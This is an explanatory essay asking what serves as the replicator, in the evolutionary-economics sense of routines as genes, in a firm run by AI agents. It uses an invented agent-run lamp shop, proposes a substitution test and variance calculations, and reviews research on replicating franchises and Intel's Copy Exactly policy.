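# What serves as the replicator in an AI-run organization

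## Routines as the genes of firms, and the parts of an AI-run organization

In evolutionary economics, a routine is a regular, repeatable way in which an organization does something, such as handling a refund or reordering steel. In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter proposed that routines do for firms roughly what genes do for organisms. They had in mind firms staffed by people, whose habits held the routines in place. An AI-run organization is a firm or similar body in which AI agents (programs that use an AI model to decide what to do and then do it) make most operating decisions, whoever owns it. Such an organization also has routines, but it has no staff whose habits hold them in place, so what plays the part of the gene there is an open question.

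### What Nelson and Winter claimed

Nelson and Winter's book argued against the textbook theory of the firm, in which a firm picks the most profitable option from a known list. Milton Friedman had defended that theory in 1953 with an evolutionary argument. He argued that, whatever managers think they are doing, competition drives out firms that fail to maximize profit, so economists may treat the survivors as if they maximized. Winter (2016), in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, recalls examining this argument in his dissertation with simple models of an industry under selection. Its conclusion depended on assumptions that Friedman never mentioned. Around the same time, researchers at the Carnegie Institute of Technology were studying how large companies set prices and output. They found managers following standard operating procedures, with little sign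 that anyone worked out the best choice case by case. Nelson and Winter kept Friedman's idea of selection but dropped maximization. In their theory, firms follow routines that differ from firm to firm, and the market selects among the firms.

Routines need three properties to act as the genes of firms. They persist, so a firm handles orders this month much as it did last month. They are heritable, so a firm's second plant runs much like its first. And some work better than others, so the firms that have them grow and those routines account for more of the industry. Suppose five of ten equal-sized lamp shops ship on the day of the order. If those five grow by 20 percent a year while the others don't grow, same-day shipping rises from 50 percent of sales to about 67 percent after four years, although no shop has changed how it ships. An economist who saw only the industry totals might conclude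 that lamp sellers had learned to ship faster.

Nelson and Winter put limits on the analogy. They said they had no interest in biological parallels for their own sake, and they called their theory Lamarckian, meaning that a firm can acquire a new routine during its life and pass it on. Firms in trouble also look for new routines, whereas genetic mutations are not directed toward what an animal needs. The theory best fits large organizations that provide visibly the same goods or services over long periods, and they conceded that it fits research laboratories and consulting firms poorly.

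### Where a human routine resides

Nelson and Winter's account of where a firm stores its routines begins with individual skill. A skilled driver or typist runs through a sequence in which each step sets off the next, makes many small choices without noticing them, and could not fully explain the process. Following the philosopher Michael Polanyi, they call such knowledge tacit. They borrow an example from the psychologist George Miller and two colleagues, in which a student can take a few minutes to memorize a written description of how to land an airplane and still be unable to land one. Tacitness comes in degrees, however, and in emergencies people on the ground have talked complete novices through a landing by radio.

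Organizations, in their phrase, "remember by doing". The members of a firm remember how to do their jobs because they do them every day, and one person's work cues the next person's, as when a half-built product arrives at a station on an assembly line. Firms also keep written records, but these cannot hold everything, and even where they could, storing knowledge by using a routine often costs less than writing it down. Winter separates the "nominal routine", the procedure as somebody wrote it, from the true routine, the pattern that people actually repeat, which can differ from the written one.

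A human routine is hard to identify because it is spread across several people's habits, nobody involved can describe all of it, and the document named after it may be wrong.

### Replicators and interactors

Richard Dawkins called genes replicators, a more general term that he defined as "anything in the universe of which copies are made". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001), he named three properties of replicators: longevity, fecundity (yielding many copies) and copy-fidelity (how closely a copy matches its original). Taken literally, his definition covers any photocopied sheet of paper. A narrower definition is more useful for questions about firms: a replicator is something that people, machines or cells copy, and whose differences affect the results and reappear in later copies. For example, a typo in a recipe meets this definition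 if it spoils the cake and the cakes of everyone who copies the recipe.

Dawkins called organisms the "vehicles" of their genes. The philosopher David Hull thought the word too passive, since it suggests that an organism merely carries its genes. He proposed "interactor" for something that meets its surroundings as a single unit and so causes some replicators to be copied more than others. When a moth's dark wings hide it from a bird, the moth is the interactor and its genes for dark wings are replicators. In a market, the interactor is whatever wins customers, signs contracts and can go bankrupt.

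Hodgson and Knudsen (2004), in *The Firm as an Interactor*, used the terms replicator and interactor to clarify the claim that routines are genes. On their account, people's habits and organizations' routines are replicators, and the firm is the interactor that hosts the routines. They define a habit as a disposition, which may go unused for a long time, rather than as behaviour. One person's habit produces behaviour, which a second person imitates or conforms to until repetition makes it their own habit. The two habits produce similar behaviour, but the wiring of the two brains probably differs. Because habits are copied through behaviour, the learner can also pick up quirks in the performance, which is how acquired characteristics can be inherited.

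A routine is to an organization what a habit is to a person, and it depends on many people's habits that cue one another. Hodgson and Knudsen point out that a firm that works only on weekdays still has its routines over the weekend, because it keeps the capacity to perform them. Routines travel between firms when employees change jobs, when consultants bring methods with them, or when managers model a second plant on the first. The main conditions for replication are that the original helps cause the copy and supplies the information that makes the two alike, and Hodgson and Knudsen think routines meet the conditions. They grant that routines don't last as long as genes and are copied less faithfully. They also think organizations are probably worse at imitation than individuals, and some writers hold that nobody can copy a corporation at all.

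Their case for the firm as interactor rests on a test of shared fate. Write $p_{i,j}$ for the probability that $i$ expires if $j$ expires, and let $\varepsilon$ be a small positive number. If $w$ is an interactor, every replicator $r$ that belongs to it must almost certainly perish with it:

$$p_{r,w} \ge 1-\varepsilon$$

Any replicator or interactor $x$ that does not belong to it must be nearly independent of it, in both directions:

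$$p_{x,w} < \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad p_{w,x} < \varepsilon$$

Two further conditions are that the replicators are parts of $w$ and interact with the outside world through it, and that the properties of $w$ determine the replicators' expected number of successors. Hodgson and Knudsen argue that a firm meets both. When it goes bust, its routines usually disappear too, and profitable firms spread their routines by growing and by attracting imitators. The bookkeeper's personal habits do not count as parts of the firm, because a bookkeeper can take them to another employer. A team inside the firm is usually not an interactor, because it dissolves when the firm does. A team may survive a takeover inside the company that bought its employer, but Hodgson and Knudsen read the research on mergers as showing that this seldom happens.

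Hodgson, in *Understanding Organizational Evolution*, later restated the idea in terms that fit software very closely. There, a replicator is program-like information that an interactor holds and that guides how the interactor develops. But Hodgson also insists that no habit copies itself directly into another the way a strand of DNA does.

Both versions assume that each level has its characteristic replicator: habits for individuals, routines for organizations. In *The extended replicator*, Sterelny, Smith and Dickison (1996) argued that even in biology, genes are not the only replicators. One of their cases is a burrow used by generation after generation of animals, whose features pass from parents to offspring without being carried by DNA. Dawkins would describe the burrow as an effect of genes for burrowing. Sterelny and colleagues count it as a replicator, along with the songs that young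 birds learn and the nest sites to which they return. To qualify, something must be copied by a process whose function is to preserve what the copied thing does, and its copies must go on to yield further copies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy judges that the two descriptions can handle all the same cases and differ mainly in convenience. That may be so for burrows, but for a firm with several copyable parts, Sterelny and colleagues' view has the advantage of not assuming that only one of them can be the replicator.

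The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith is more sceptical still, arguing that natural selection doesn't require faithful copying. It needs only variation, differences in success that result from it, and offspring that resemble their parents more than they resemble the population at large. If he is right, replicators are a special case, and a population of firms could evolve without any. Firms run by people may evolve this way, since their routines are copied only roughly. Firms that run on computer files are more likely to have a replicator, because files can be copied exactly.

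### An online shop run by agents

The behaviour of an AI-run firm comes from a small number of files and agreements. Somebody can copy, replace or delete most of these one at a time, which nobody can do with a refund clerk's habits. But being able to separate the parts is not enough to identify which one holds a given routine, as an invented example shows.

An online shop sells bicycle lamps. One agent answers customers, another orders stock, a third keeps the books and pays the bills, and the human owner checks on the shop once a month. When a customer reports a broken lamp that cost less than $40, the customer agent refunds the money at once. Above $40, it asks for a photograph first. This refund routine could be in any of six places.

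**Model weights** are the learned numbers that make up an AI model. The lamp shop rents its model from an AI company, which runs the same weights for many other businesses. The refund routine could be in the weights if the model, without any instruction, tends to approve small refunds easily and to want evidence for larger ones. It would be surprising to find a cutoff at exactly $40 there, but not a general tendency like this.

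The **system prompt** is standing text that the model receives before it starts work. In the lamp shop it describes each agent's job and the shop's policies. One sentence in it, giving the $40 limit and the rule about photographs, would be enough to produce the routine.

Perhaps nobody wrote such a sentence. The shop also has a **memory store**, the records that agents write during work and read later. In March a customer with a $25 lamp complained bitterly about having to send a photograph. The agent paid the customer and noted in the store that photographs are not worth requesting for items below $40. Agents have followed that note since.

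**Tool code** is the software through which the agents act, including the program that calls the model and passes it each message. In the lamp shop, the refund function might pay any sum under $40 and reject a larger one unless a picture is attached. The shop would then follow the routine even if the customer agent tried to send a larger refund without a picture.

**Contracts** are the shop's agreements with suppliers, payment companies and others. Suppose the lamp manufacturer reimburses the shop for broken lamps without proof if they cost less than $40, but requires a photograph for more expensive ones. An agent trying only to avoid losing money will soon handle refunds the same way, even if the shop has no written refund rule.

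**Capital structure** means who has put money into the firm and on what terms. If the owner paid for everything out of savings, the shop can be casual about refunds. If a bank lent the money on condition that the shop document every payout above $40, the shop needs the photographs to satisfy the bank.

In a real shop the routine would more likely come from several parts. The system prompt might tell the agent to settle small claims quickly and to ask for evidence when the sum is significant. The weights would determine how the agent interprets "significant", a note in the memory store might set the figure at $40, and the tool code might block anything above $200. With a different model and the same prompt, the threshold could drop to $15. No single file would contain the routine, although every file can be inspected.

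The student pilot helps explain why one sentence can do so much in this shop. A manual fails a novice because the novice lacks the skill the manual assumes. The model already has considerable general skill at dealing with customers, so a short text can steer it. That skill is in the weights, and it is tacit in something close to Nelson and Winter's sense. They remark in a footnote that a complex machine may embody tacit knowledge, because it does its job though nobody can explain how. In human firms, what people cannot articulate is also hard to pass on, and much of their picture of slow, imperfect inheritance depends on this. Unlike a pilot's skill, though, model weights can be copied exactly by anyone who has the file.

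Hodgson and Knudsen's test of shared fate also gives unfamiliar answers. If the lamp shop goes bankrupt, the model carries on serving the AI company's other customers, so by their first condition the weights are not part of the firm, just as the bookkeeper's habits were not. Yet if the AI company withdraws the model and the shop cannot switch to another, the shop may fail, which breaks the rule that nothing outside an interactor should be able to destroy it. The prompt, the notes and the code are files, and a backup of them can outlast the company. Human routines die with a firm largely because the staff scatter, whereas the lamp shop's operations could resume from a backup if somebody still had a model to run it on. The loan and the shares are the parts most likely to end with the legal company, and even some of the contracts could pass to a buyer.

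Dawkins's work on genes offers a way to think about the combination of model, code and prompts. How long a stretch of DNA counts as one replicator depends on how often reproduction breaks it up. A species without sex passes on its DNA whole, so its entire genome can count as a single replicator. If every new lamp shop took all its parts from one older shop, the whole bundle would also behave as one replicator, and it would hardly matter which part held the refund routine. If new shops rent the model from one company, buy the code from another and write their own prompts, each part has a separate history, and it matters a great deal which one holds the routine.

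A customer with a cracked lamp gets the same treatment in every version of the shop, but the versions differ when the owner opens a second shop. If the routine is a sentence in the system prompt, the second shop has it only if somebody copies the sentence. If it is a tendency in the model's weights, the second shop has it as soon as it rents the same model, and so does any competitor who rents that model, even one who has never heard of the first shop.

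## How to test which part is inherited

If the owner's second lamp shop has the same refund routine as the first, the routine may have come from copied files, from the shared model, or from a company template (a package of roles, instructions and skills for setting up an organization of agents). Customers would notice no difference, so to find out which part carries a routine from one organization to the next, we need a definition of copying and then an experiment.

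### What makes one thing a copy of another

*Information, Complexity and Generative Replication* (Hodgson and Knudsen, 2007) begins with three conditions that most definitions of replication share. *Causal implication* means the original helps produce the copy, at least in the sense that this copy would not exist without it. *Similarity* means the copy resembles the original in the respects that matter. *Information transfer* means whatever makes the two alike came from the original.

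Requiring information transfer rules out many cases that look like copying. The anthropologist Dan Sperber gives the example of laughter. One person's laugh can set off a similar laugh in another, but Sperber doesn't count the second laugh as a copy because that person already knew how to laugh. Hodgson and Knudsen think the line is less sharp, since the second person may pick up the loudness or style of the first laugh. If two lamp shops are generous with small refunds only because they rent the same model, neither has copied the other. But a shared cutoff of exactly $40 suggests that some information passed between them.

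A photocopy meets all three conditions. Without the original sheet there would be no copy, the two sheets look alike, and the marks on the copy came from the original. Hodgson and Knudsen add a condition to define a narrower class, which they call generative replicators. A generative replicator must be a material thing containing a "conditional generative mechanism", a kind of program. When signals from the environment set it off, the program issues instructions that guide the development of the interactor. A gene qualifies because conditions in the cell can start it directing the production of a protein, and a habit qualifies because a cue can trigger it. A photocopy fails because it doesn't respond to any signal by issuing instructions. Fire can change a photocopy, but Hodgson and Knudsen don't count destructive influences as signals.

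Hodgson and Knudsen also build this idea into stricter versions of the other conditions. The copy must be able to replicate, and its generative mechanism must both resemble the original's and come from it. A photocopy meets the older, looser versions of similarity and information transfer but fails the stricter ones. Hodgson and Knudsen leave open whether a photocopy is a replicator in some broader sense. They care about generative replicators because, following the mathematician John von Neumann, they think only these can produce structures of ever greater complexity.

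A system prompt printed and left in a drawer fails the generative condition, as a photocopy does. When a model is given the same text, the text helps determine how the organization responds to a customer's message. The prompt needs the model to produce that response, but genes aren't self-sufficient either. Hodgson and Knudsen accept that genes don't hold enough information to build an organism and that they depend on cell structures inherited alongside them. By that standard, a prompt in use meets the condition, and so do model weights, tool code and the notes in a memory store. The condition therefore doesn't help much in choosing among them.

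### Why observation is not enough

*Generative Replication and the Evolution of Complexity*, a later paper by Hodgson and Knudsen, applies the same conditions to the routines of organizations and retells a story from the historian Elting Morison. During the Second World War, an army hitched an old light artillery piece to trucks for coastal defence. Its crew fired slowly because everyone stopped and stood to attention each time until the gun had gone off. Experts who studied the crew could not explain this, but an old colonel recognized that the men were holding the horses. The horses were long gone, but generations of drill had passed on the routine.

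Hodgson and Knudsen conclude that researchers should look for the disposition behind a routine by manipulating conditions in experiments. One reason is that two kinds of error can make behaviour irregular. A *copy error* changes the disposition, so later copies have the change too. A *read error* is a mistake in applying an intact disposition. In the lamp shop, typing the limit as $400 instead of $40 while copying the prompt would be a copy error, and an agent overlooking the limit one afternoon would be a read error.

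Hodgson and Knudsen compared errors in copying rules with errors in reading inputs, using a simulation of 100 simple entities arranged in a ring. Each entity had a rule for updating its state from its own state and those of its two neighbours, and each passed its rule on for 10,000 steps. They measured complexity, roughly how much order the population kept, on a scale up to 100. With no copy error, complexity came close to 100 even when entities misread their inputs half the time. With even the lowest nonzero rate of copy error they tried, it never did. They admit that the model is extremely abstract, and that a measure based on information was bound to fall when copying was unreliable. The distinction is still useful for organizations that run on files, because a prompt can be copied without error while the model uses it quite erratically. Such a firm could look disorderly from day to day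 and still pass on its routines intact, so a handful of refunds is poor evidence about the shop's routine.

Doubrovinski (2026), in *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata*, offers a more exact reason to experiment. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that change state step by step, following a fixed rule that takes account of their neighbours' states. Doubrovinski asks how to distinguish a pattern on the grid that reproduces itself from one that its environment merely copies. The model case is a machine whose design von Neumann presented in 1948 and later worked out on such a grid. Its constructor builds whatever a stored description specifies, and its copier duplicates that description without interpreting it. A controller runs the constructor, then the copier, and puts the duplicate into the new machine.

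In this machine, a change to the description appears in the offspring because the copier duplicates whatever the description contains. A change to the machinery does not appear, because the constructor builds the offspring's machinery from the unaltered description. Puppies of a dog with a docked tail have full tails for much the same reason. Doubrovinski uses this difference to define an object's code (its stored description, whether or not it is software) and its machinery. A region of the parent is heritable if, for at least half of all possible rewritings of it, one can recover the new content almost completely from the offspring. It belongs to the machinery if, for at least half of the possible rewritings, the offspring carries almost no information about the change.

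Doubrovinski compares two imaginary worlds to show that we can't tell which part of a machine is inherited just by watching it reproduce. In one world, each parent's offspring get machinery built from the code. In the other, they get a direct copy of the parent's machinery. If both worlds start with the same object, whose machinery already matches its code, the two family trees will be identical forever, and no analysis of them can reveal which world is which. But if you alter the first object's machinery, its children will have the original machinery in the world that builds from code and the altered machinery in the world that copies.

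The owner of the two lamp shops has the same problem. Suppose both shops' prompts contain the $40 limit. The second prompt may be a copy of the first, or a setup script may have written both from a template, and the two shops would look the same either way. To find out, the owner could change the limit in the first shop to $55 and open a third shop in the usual way. A $55 limit in the third shop would suggest that its prompt was copied from the first shop's, while a $40 limit would suggest that it came from the template. The owner could also read the setup script, an advantage that students of cellular automata lack in Doubrovinski's example. But reading the script doesn't show how each file affects the shop's behaviour, so the owner still has to change something to learn that.

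Doubrovinski's full definition of a self-reproducer requires more than heritable code. The object must proliferate, its machinery must be recoverable from its code, and removing the machinery must stop the code from being copied. This last requirement excludes a grid whose rule duplicates every pattern, because the rule does the copying. For the same reason, a lamp shop that relies on a hosting service that can clone any folder is not a self-reproducer. The shop's prompt can still be the inherited part. Godfrey-Smith (2000), in *The Replicator in Retrospect*, counts one thing as a replicate of another if the two are similar and the original was causally responsible for the similarity. A page on a photocopier meets this definition because it is responsible for what appears on the copy, even though it does none of the copying.

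Doubrovinski proves that the full definition excludes the grid that copies everything, but only conjectures that it includes von Neumann's machine. Proving this would require showing, among other things, that the machine's descendants never collide. The test below doesn't depend on that conjecture, because it uses only Doubrovinski's method of changing a part and examining the offspring.

### The substitution test

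The substitution test applies this method to one part of an organization at a time.

1. Give the organization a fixed set of cases, such as 50 refund requests, and run each of them many times, since agents make read errors.
2. Change one part, leave everything else alone, and run the same cases again.
3. Set up a new organization from the changed one, using whatever procedure the owner normally uses.
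4. See whether the new organization has the change.

Two answers come out of this, one about behaviour and one about the copy, and together they give four outcomes.

| | The copy has the change | The copy lacks the change |
|---|---|---|
| **Behaviour changes** | Replicator | Part of the surroundings |
| **Behaviour stays the same** | Inert passenger | Irrelevant |

In the lamp shop, the $40 limit in the prompt is a replicator if the owner opens new shops by copying the prompt. A programmer's comment in the tool code is an inert passenger, since it is copied with the code but has no effect. The payment company's cap on daily refunds is part of the surroundings if each new shop has to negotiate its own. The name of the shop's server is irrelevant if every shop gets a new name and no agent uses it.

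"Surroundings" includes some things that are physically inside the organization. If the owner starts each new shop with an empty memory store, the first shop's notes count as surroundings, just as the payment company's cap does, even if they strongly affect its refunds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a biological parallel in the immune system. Some immune cells mutate and multiply until they bind well to a particular invader, but these improvements are lost when the animal dies, and its young have to develop their own.

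Dawkins had already sorted replicators along similar lines, as Freitas and Merkle (2004) explain in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. He called a replicator active if it influences its own chances of being copied, and passive if it doesn't, like a stretch of DNA that the cell never transcribes. He also called it germ-line if it could be the ancestor of an indefinitely long line of copies, and dead-end if it could not. An inert passenger is close to his passive replicator. But the substitution test is less demanding than his definition of "active", because it checks only whether a part affects what the organization does. A change in the refund limit can do that without making the shop any more or less likely to have successors.

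The outcome depends on how people make the copy. Xie (2026) points out in *Dalek* that when an agent writes itself a new tool, things outside the agent, such as the deployment script and the human operator's choices, usually determine whether a copy will have that tool. Xie's system, Dalek, follows von Neumann's design. A language model writes new capabilities, a compiler checks them, and those that pass go into a description that every descendant receives. The same agent-written refund tool could therefore be part of the surroundings in an ordinary agent system and a replicator in Dalek. A report that the tool code is the replicator is incomplete unless it also gives the copying procedure.

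The outcome also depends on which change the tester makes. Godfrey-Smith notes that a thing can be a replicator with respect to some changes and not others. For example, a setup script might copy the refund paragraph of a prompt word for word but fill in a new shop name each time. The copy would then inherit a change to the refund limit but not a change to the shop's name. Drastic changes tell us little about inheritance. If the owner deletes the model, the shop stops working and there may be no second shop to examine. A part can also look inert because no test case involves it, as a paragraph about battery recalls would if the tests didn't include a recall.

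To show that a part forms a lineage, the tester has to follow a change in it through at least two rounds of copying. Sterelny and colleagues require copies to give rise to further copies, and Dawkins rejects birds' nests as replicators because small errors in one nest don't persist into a third generation. If an owner cloned the first lamp shop to open the second but went back to the original template for the third, a limit changed in the first shop would reach the second but not the third.

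### How much of the difference each part explains

The test can find more than one replicator in the same organization. The usual way to determine which matters most is to measure how much of the difference between firms is associated with each part.

Four invented firms differ only in their model, A or B, and their system prompt, 1 or 2. Their monthly profits, in thousands of dollars, are as follows.

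| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| **Model B** | 20 | 40 | 30 |
| **Average** | 15 | 35 | 25 |

The variance is the average squared distance of the firms from the overall mean of 25:

$$\frac{(10-25)^2+(30-25)^2+(20-25)^2+(40-25)^2}{4}=\frac{225+25+25+225}{4}=125$$

Replacing each firm's profit with the average for its model, 20 or 30, and recalculating the variance gives the model's share. The same calculation with the prompt averages, 15 and 35, gives the prompt's share.

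$$\text{model: }\frac{(20-25)^2+(30-25)^2}{2}=25 \qquad \text{prompt: }\frac{(15-25)^2+(35-25)^2}{2}=100$$

The model explains 25/125 of the variance, or 20 percent, and the prompt explains 100/125, or 80 percent. Nothing is left over because the effects add up. Prompt 2 adds 20 with either model, and model B adds 10 with either prompt. If owners copy both parts when they open new firms, both are replicators, and it is fair to call the prompt the more important one.

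These percentages depend on the mix of firms in the population. Suppose nine firms in ten use model A, with the two prompts still evenly split. The mean falls to 21, the variance due to the model falls to 9, and the variance due to the prompt stays at 100, so the model's share drops from 20 percent to about 8. Switching to model B would still earn any firm an extra 10. If every firm uses model A, the model accounts for none of the difference between them, even though none of them could operate without a model.

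Godfrey-Smith, who doubts that evolution needs replicators at all, makes a related point about genes. Explaining how a new organism comes to exist requires the entire life cycle, whereas the replicator concept is meant to explain only how differences pass from parents to offspring. So a model that many AI-run firms share can shape nearly everything they do and still be the wrong place to look for inherited differences among them.

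Now swap the profits of the two firms that use model B.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| **Model B** | 40 | 20 | 30 |
| **Average** | 25 | 25 | 25 |

The four profits are the same numbers as before, so the variance is again 125. The model averages are still 20 and 30, so the model again explains 25, or 20 percent. Both prompts now average 25, so the prompt alone explains nothing. The rest comes from the combination of the two parts, and we can find it by subtracting each model's average from its firms' profits:

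$$\frac{(10-20)^2+(30-20)^2+(40-30)^2+(20-30)^2}{4}=100$$

That is 80 percent of the variance. The prompt's share is 0 percent even though changing the prompt moves every firm's profit by 20, because profit rises with one model and falls with the other, and the changes cancel in the average. If all firms used one model, the same two prompts would explain all of the variance, and prompt 2 would be better with model A and prompt 1 with model B.

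In the second table, neither part is clearly "the" replicator. Both pass the substitution test if owners copy them, but a new firm can't count on the value of either one alone. A successful firm has to pass on model B and prompt 1 together, and whether that pairing spreads depends on whether new firms take both parts from the same parent.

Changing one part at a time can also miss how the parts interact. The firm with model A and prompt 1 earns 10. Changing only the prompt raises profit to 30, and changing only the model raises it to 40. A tester who stopped there would expect both changes together to raise profit to 60, but they raise it only to 20. To detect this, the tester has to run all four combinations. With two versions of each of the six parts of an AI-run organization, testing every combination takes 64 organizations.

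## Copying a human-run branch, franchise or factory

The substitution test requires a copy of the organization, and some writers doubt that human corporations ever produce one. They think a corporation has nothing like DNA, because what makes it work is in its people. If they are right, a firm whose staff are software should copy much better than any firm has so far.

### Why good firms don't multiply

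In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, replied to a claim that natural selection must operate wherever competitors for limited resources can pass on their characteristics. He asked how much selection that would produce, and turned to an equation by the geneticist George Price. In its simplest form it reads:

$$\text{change in average characteristic}=\operatorname{cov}(\text{relative fitness},\ \text{characteristic})$$

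The covariance is large when firms with more of the characteristic also have more successors. But this form of the equation assumes that successors have the characteristic as strongly as their parents did. Yudkowsky doubts that this holds for corporations, because much of a corporation's personality comes from its key officers, and a chief executive can't split in two when the firm creates a subsidiary. DNA, by contrast, passes from parent to child with about one error per hundred million bases.

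A simple model shows how much this matters. Let $x$ be the average lead of a population of firms over ordinary practice, in points of some quality. In each generation the more successful firms have more successors, so the parents of the next generation average $S$ points above the population. New firms keep a fraction $h$ of their parents' lead and lose the rest. The next generation's average is then $h(x+S)$, and the population stops improving when

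$$x=h(x+S),\quad\text{that is,}\quad x=\frac{hS}{1-h}$$

If new firms keep half of the lead, the population never gets more than $S$ points ahead, and it reaches seven-eighths of that limit after three generations. If they keep 99 percent, it can get up to $99S$ points ahead.

Yudkowsky compares corporations to stars. Stars that explode early are missing from the night sky, but this doesn't make the next stars last longer. Bankruptcy similarly removes incompetent firms, but the survivors' complicated features come mostly from the people who designed them. He adds that corporations haven't had time to evolve much. A gene with a 3 percent advantage takes 768 generations to spread, and even perfectly copied corporations would be at most ten generations old.

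Gwern Branwen argues in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* that corporations vary and face selection but cannot replicate, because they consist of people. Some firms are much more efficient than others, and the gaps last. If the best firms could clone themselves, they would take over one industry after another and then lose to their own improved copies. Instead, a large company's new division may have none of what made the parent good, and an acquired firm keeps its old character. But a firm might also fail to spread because its strengths don't matter in other industries, or because a monopoly keeps it out.

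The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *What fully automated firms will look like*, quotes Branwen and argues that AI removes the obstacle. If AI systems could do almost anything a person can, he argues, a company could copy its best engineer with "skills, judgment, and tacit knowledge intact", or a whole team whose members work well together. It could also make 100 copies of a gifted AI founder and give each one $100 million and an industry to enter. The copies could pool what they learned. Patel is only 25 percent sure that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work.

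A lamp-shop agent's skill at its job depends on its weights, prompt and memory store, so a copy has the same skill only if someone copies all three. Patel instead treats an AI worker as something that is always copied whole.

Yudkowsky and Branwen mostly discuss spinoffs and new divisions, which parent companies seldom design as replicas. Shop chains and chip makers do try to make replicas, and researchers have studied several of them.

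### A working shop as the original

In *Replication as Strategy* (2001), Sidney Winter and Gabriel Szulanski set out a theory of companies that open many similar outlets, as McDonald's does. They found such companies in more than 60 industries. They argue that a company first has to discover its formula, whereas other scholars tended to see these companies as exploiting a simple one. The company experiments with its outlets until the business model works well, and only then freezes the model and copies it on a large scale.

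Their theory distinguishes the knowledge a company would like to copy from what it can copy. The *Arrow core*, named after the economist Kenneth Arrow, is the ideal set of information about the business. Friesl and Larty explain in *Replication of Routines and Capabilities* (2010) that it covers what creates value, how to reproduce it, and which conditions help or hurt. Like other information, it can serve a hundred shops as well as one. The company can copy a *template*, which is an existing outlet that works.

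Nobody can simply read the Arrow core off the template. According to Bengtsson and Lindkvist, in *Replication*, Winter and Szulanski think much of it lies in tacit routines, so they recommend that a new outlet copy a working one and learn partly through experience. A handbook carries some of the information, and the working branch supplies the rest.

Jensen and Szulanski (2007), in *Template use and the effectiveness of knowledge transfer*, tested the value of a working example at Rank Xerox, Xerox's European arm. They followed three successive attempts to transfer practices across 15 countries over eight years. According to Friesl and Larty's summary, a working example gave people something to check their version against and helped persuade those who resisted the new practice.

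Other evidence suggests a smaller role for the working branch. Bengtsson and Lindkvist note that in Szulanski's study of the bank Banc One, central staff and explicit routines seemed to do much of the transferring. Baden-Fuller and Winter (2005), in *Replicating Organizational Knowledge*, followed two organizations with many units and concluded that units working from principles can sometimes match the speed, cost and quality of units that copy a template. The people in such a unit must already know enough to turn a principle into a practice, which the lamp shop's model may be able to do from its first day.

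### Franchises that follow the plan

Mail Boxes Etc. sells postal and business services through franchised shops. Abroad, it sold "master licensees" the right to build a network of shops across a country, and gave each a 52-week plan with 335 steps. Szulanski and Jensen (2008), in *Growing through copying*, measured how closely licensees in 23 countries followed the plan and compared that with how fast their networks grew. The routine they studied was thus for making more shops rather than for running one.

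BYU News' *When innovation hurts* reports that licensees followed about half the steps on average. Following another 33 steps, or ten percent of the plan, was associated with 20 more shops over eight years, and following the whole plan with 163 more. These gains aren't proportional, since five increases of ten percent would give only 100 more shops, so neither figure is a safe rule of thumb. After eight years, the advantage of copying faded and fitting the local market became more important.

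The Austrian licensee thought the plan couldn't work in Austria without changes and recruited more educated franchisees who could innovate. These franchisees expected higher returns than the business produced, fewer people wanted to join, and growth slowed. The Canadian licensee also had doubts but copied the plan exactly for four years and changed it only after understanding why it worked. Canada became the company's second-largest network.

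Canada also resembles the United States more than Austria does, and nobody assigned licensees at random to follow or ignore the plan. Licensees in easier markets may have had less reason to change it, which would make the plan look better than it was. An earlier field investigation of franchising across borders, Szulanski and Jensen's *Presumptive adaptation and the effectiveness of knowledge transfer* (2006), also favours close copying. Networks stalled when licensees adapted so early that they could no longer use the original to diagnose problems, while those that stayed close to the original grew quickly. Jensen and Szulanski's *Stickiness and the Adaptation of Organizational Practices* analysed 122 transfers inside companies and found, contrary to the researchers' expectations, that adapting a practice made it harder to move across a border.

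Szulanski and Jensen did not need to know why the plan worked. Jensen told BYU News that "nobody knows for sure which of those 335 steps are important". If the steps interact, finding out by experiment is hopeless, because a licensee can follow or skip each one, which makes $2^{335}$ possible plans, a 101-digit number. Copying every step avoids this problem, but it can also preserve useless ones, as when the gun crew kept its horse-holding step after the horses were gone.

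*Reproducing Knowledge*, by Winter, Szulanski and colleagues, studied nearly 2,500 American outlets of one franchise, all opened between 1991 and 2001, of which 111 closed, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *How to Replicate Success*. The head office recommended 12 products and a share of sales for each, from 36 percent for the first to 2 percent for the last. An outlet whose sales differed from this mix by one standard deviation was twice as likely to fail. So was an outlet whose share of sales from unlisted products was one standard deviation higher.

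Only about 4.5 percent of the outlets closed, so most of those that deviated still survived. Some shops may have started selling odd products because they were already struggling, although the researchers controlled for size, past growth and nearby competitors. They had no cost data, so they couldn't tell which shops made the most profit.

In these studies, the written plan and the recommended product mix gave people useful information from the centre that they didn't fully understand. This suggests that a document can hold something worth copying from a human business. But these companies also trained owners and sold them continuing membership in a network, so the owners did not rely on the documents alone.

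### Copy Exactly

In the talk *Copy Exactly* (Stanford eCorner, 2009), former Intel chairman Craig Barrett recalled that about six of the company's plants nominally ran the same technology but used different equipment and recipes, because each plant's manager decided how to run it. This made it nearly impossible to move a product between plants. Barrett called together 21 senior manufacturing executives and told them that every plant would become the same. When one asked whether they could vote, he said yes, but that he had 22 votes. The plants ended up with the same equipment, recipes and even paint.

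Under the policy, engineers copy everything that might affect the process unless copying is physically impossible or a change would bring an overwhelming advantage. They compare the new plant with the original at four levels: physical inputs such as gas flows and temperatures, the results of each step, test structures on the chip, and the finished product. If something doesn't match, they must find the cause. They may not adjust another setting to compensate, since that might disturb something nobody is measuring.

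Before the policy, Intel needed about a year to match yields (the share of working chips) across plants for one generation of chips. Results were much better for two generations of equipment under the policy, and new plants matched the development line from the start. In one case, engineers traced a subtle fault to a typing error in a recipe within a week, because the plants differed in so few other ways. The comparison is between successive generations, with no group of plants that kept copying loosely, so other improvements may explain some of the gains.

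The machines carried some of the information, recipes and shared documents specified more, and the running development line remained available for comparison. Intel describes its processes as "transferred identically from a central development fab" to each plant.

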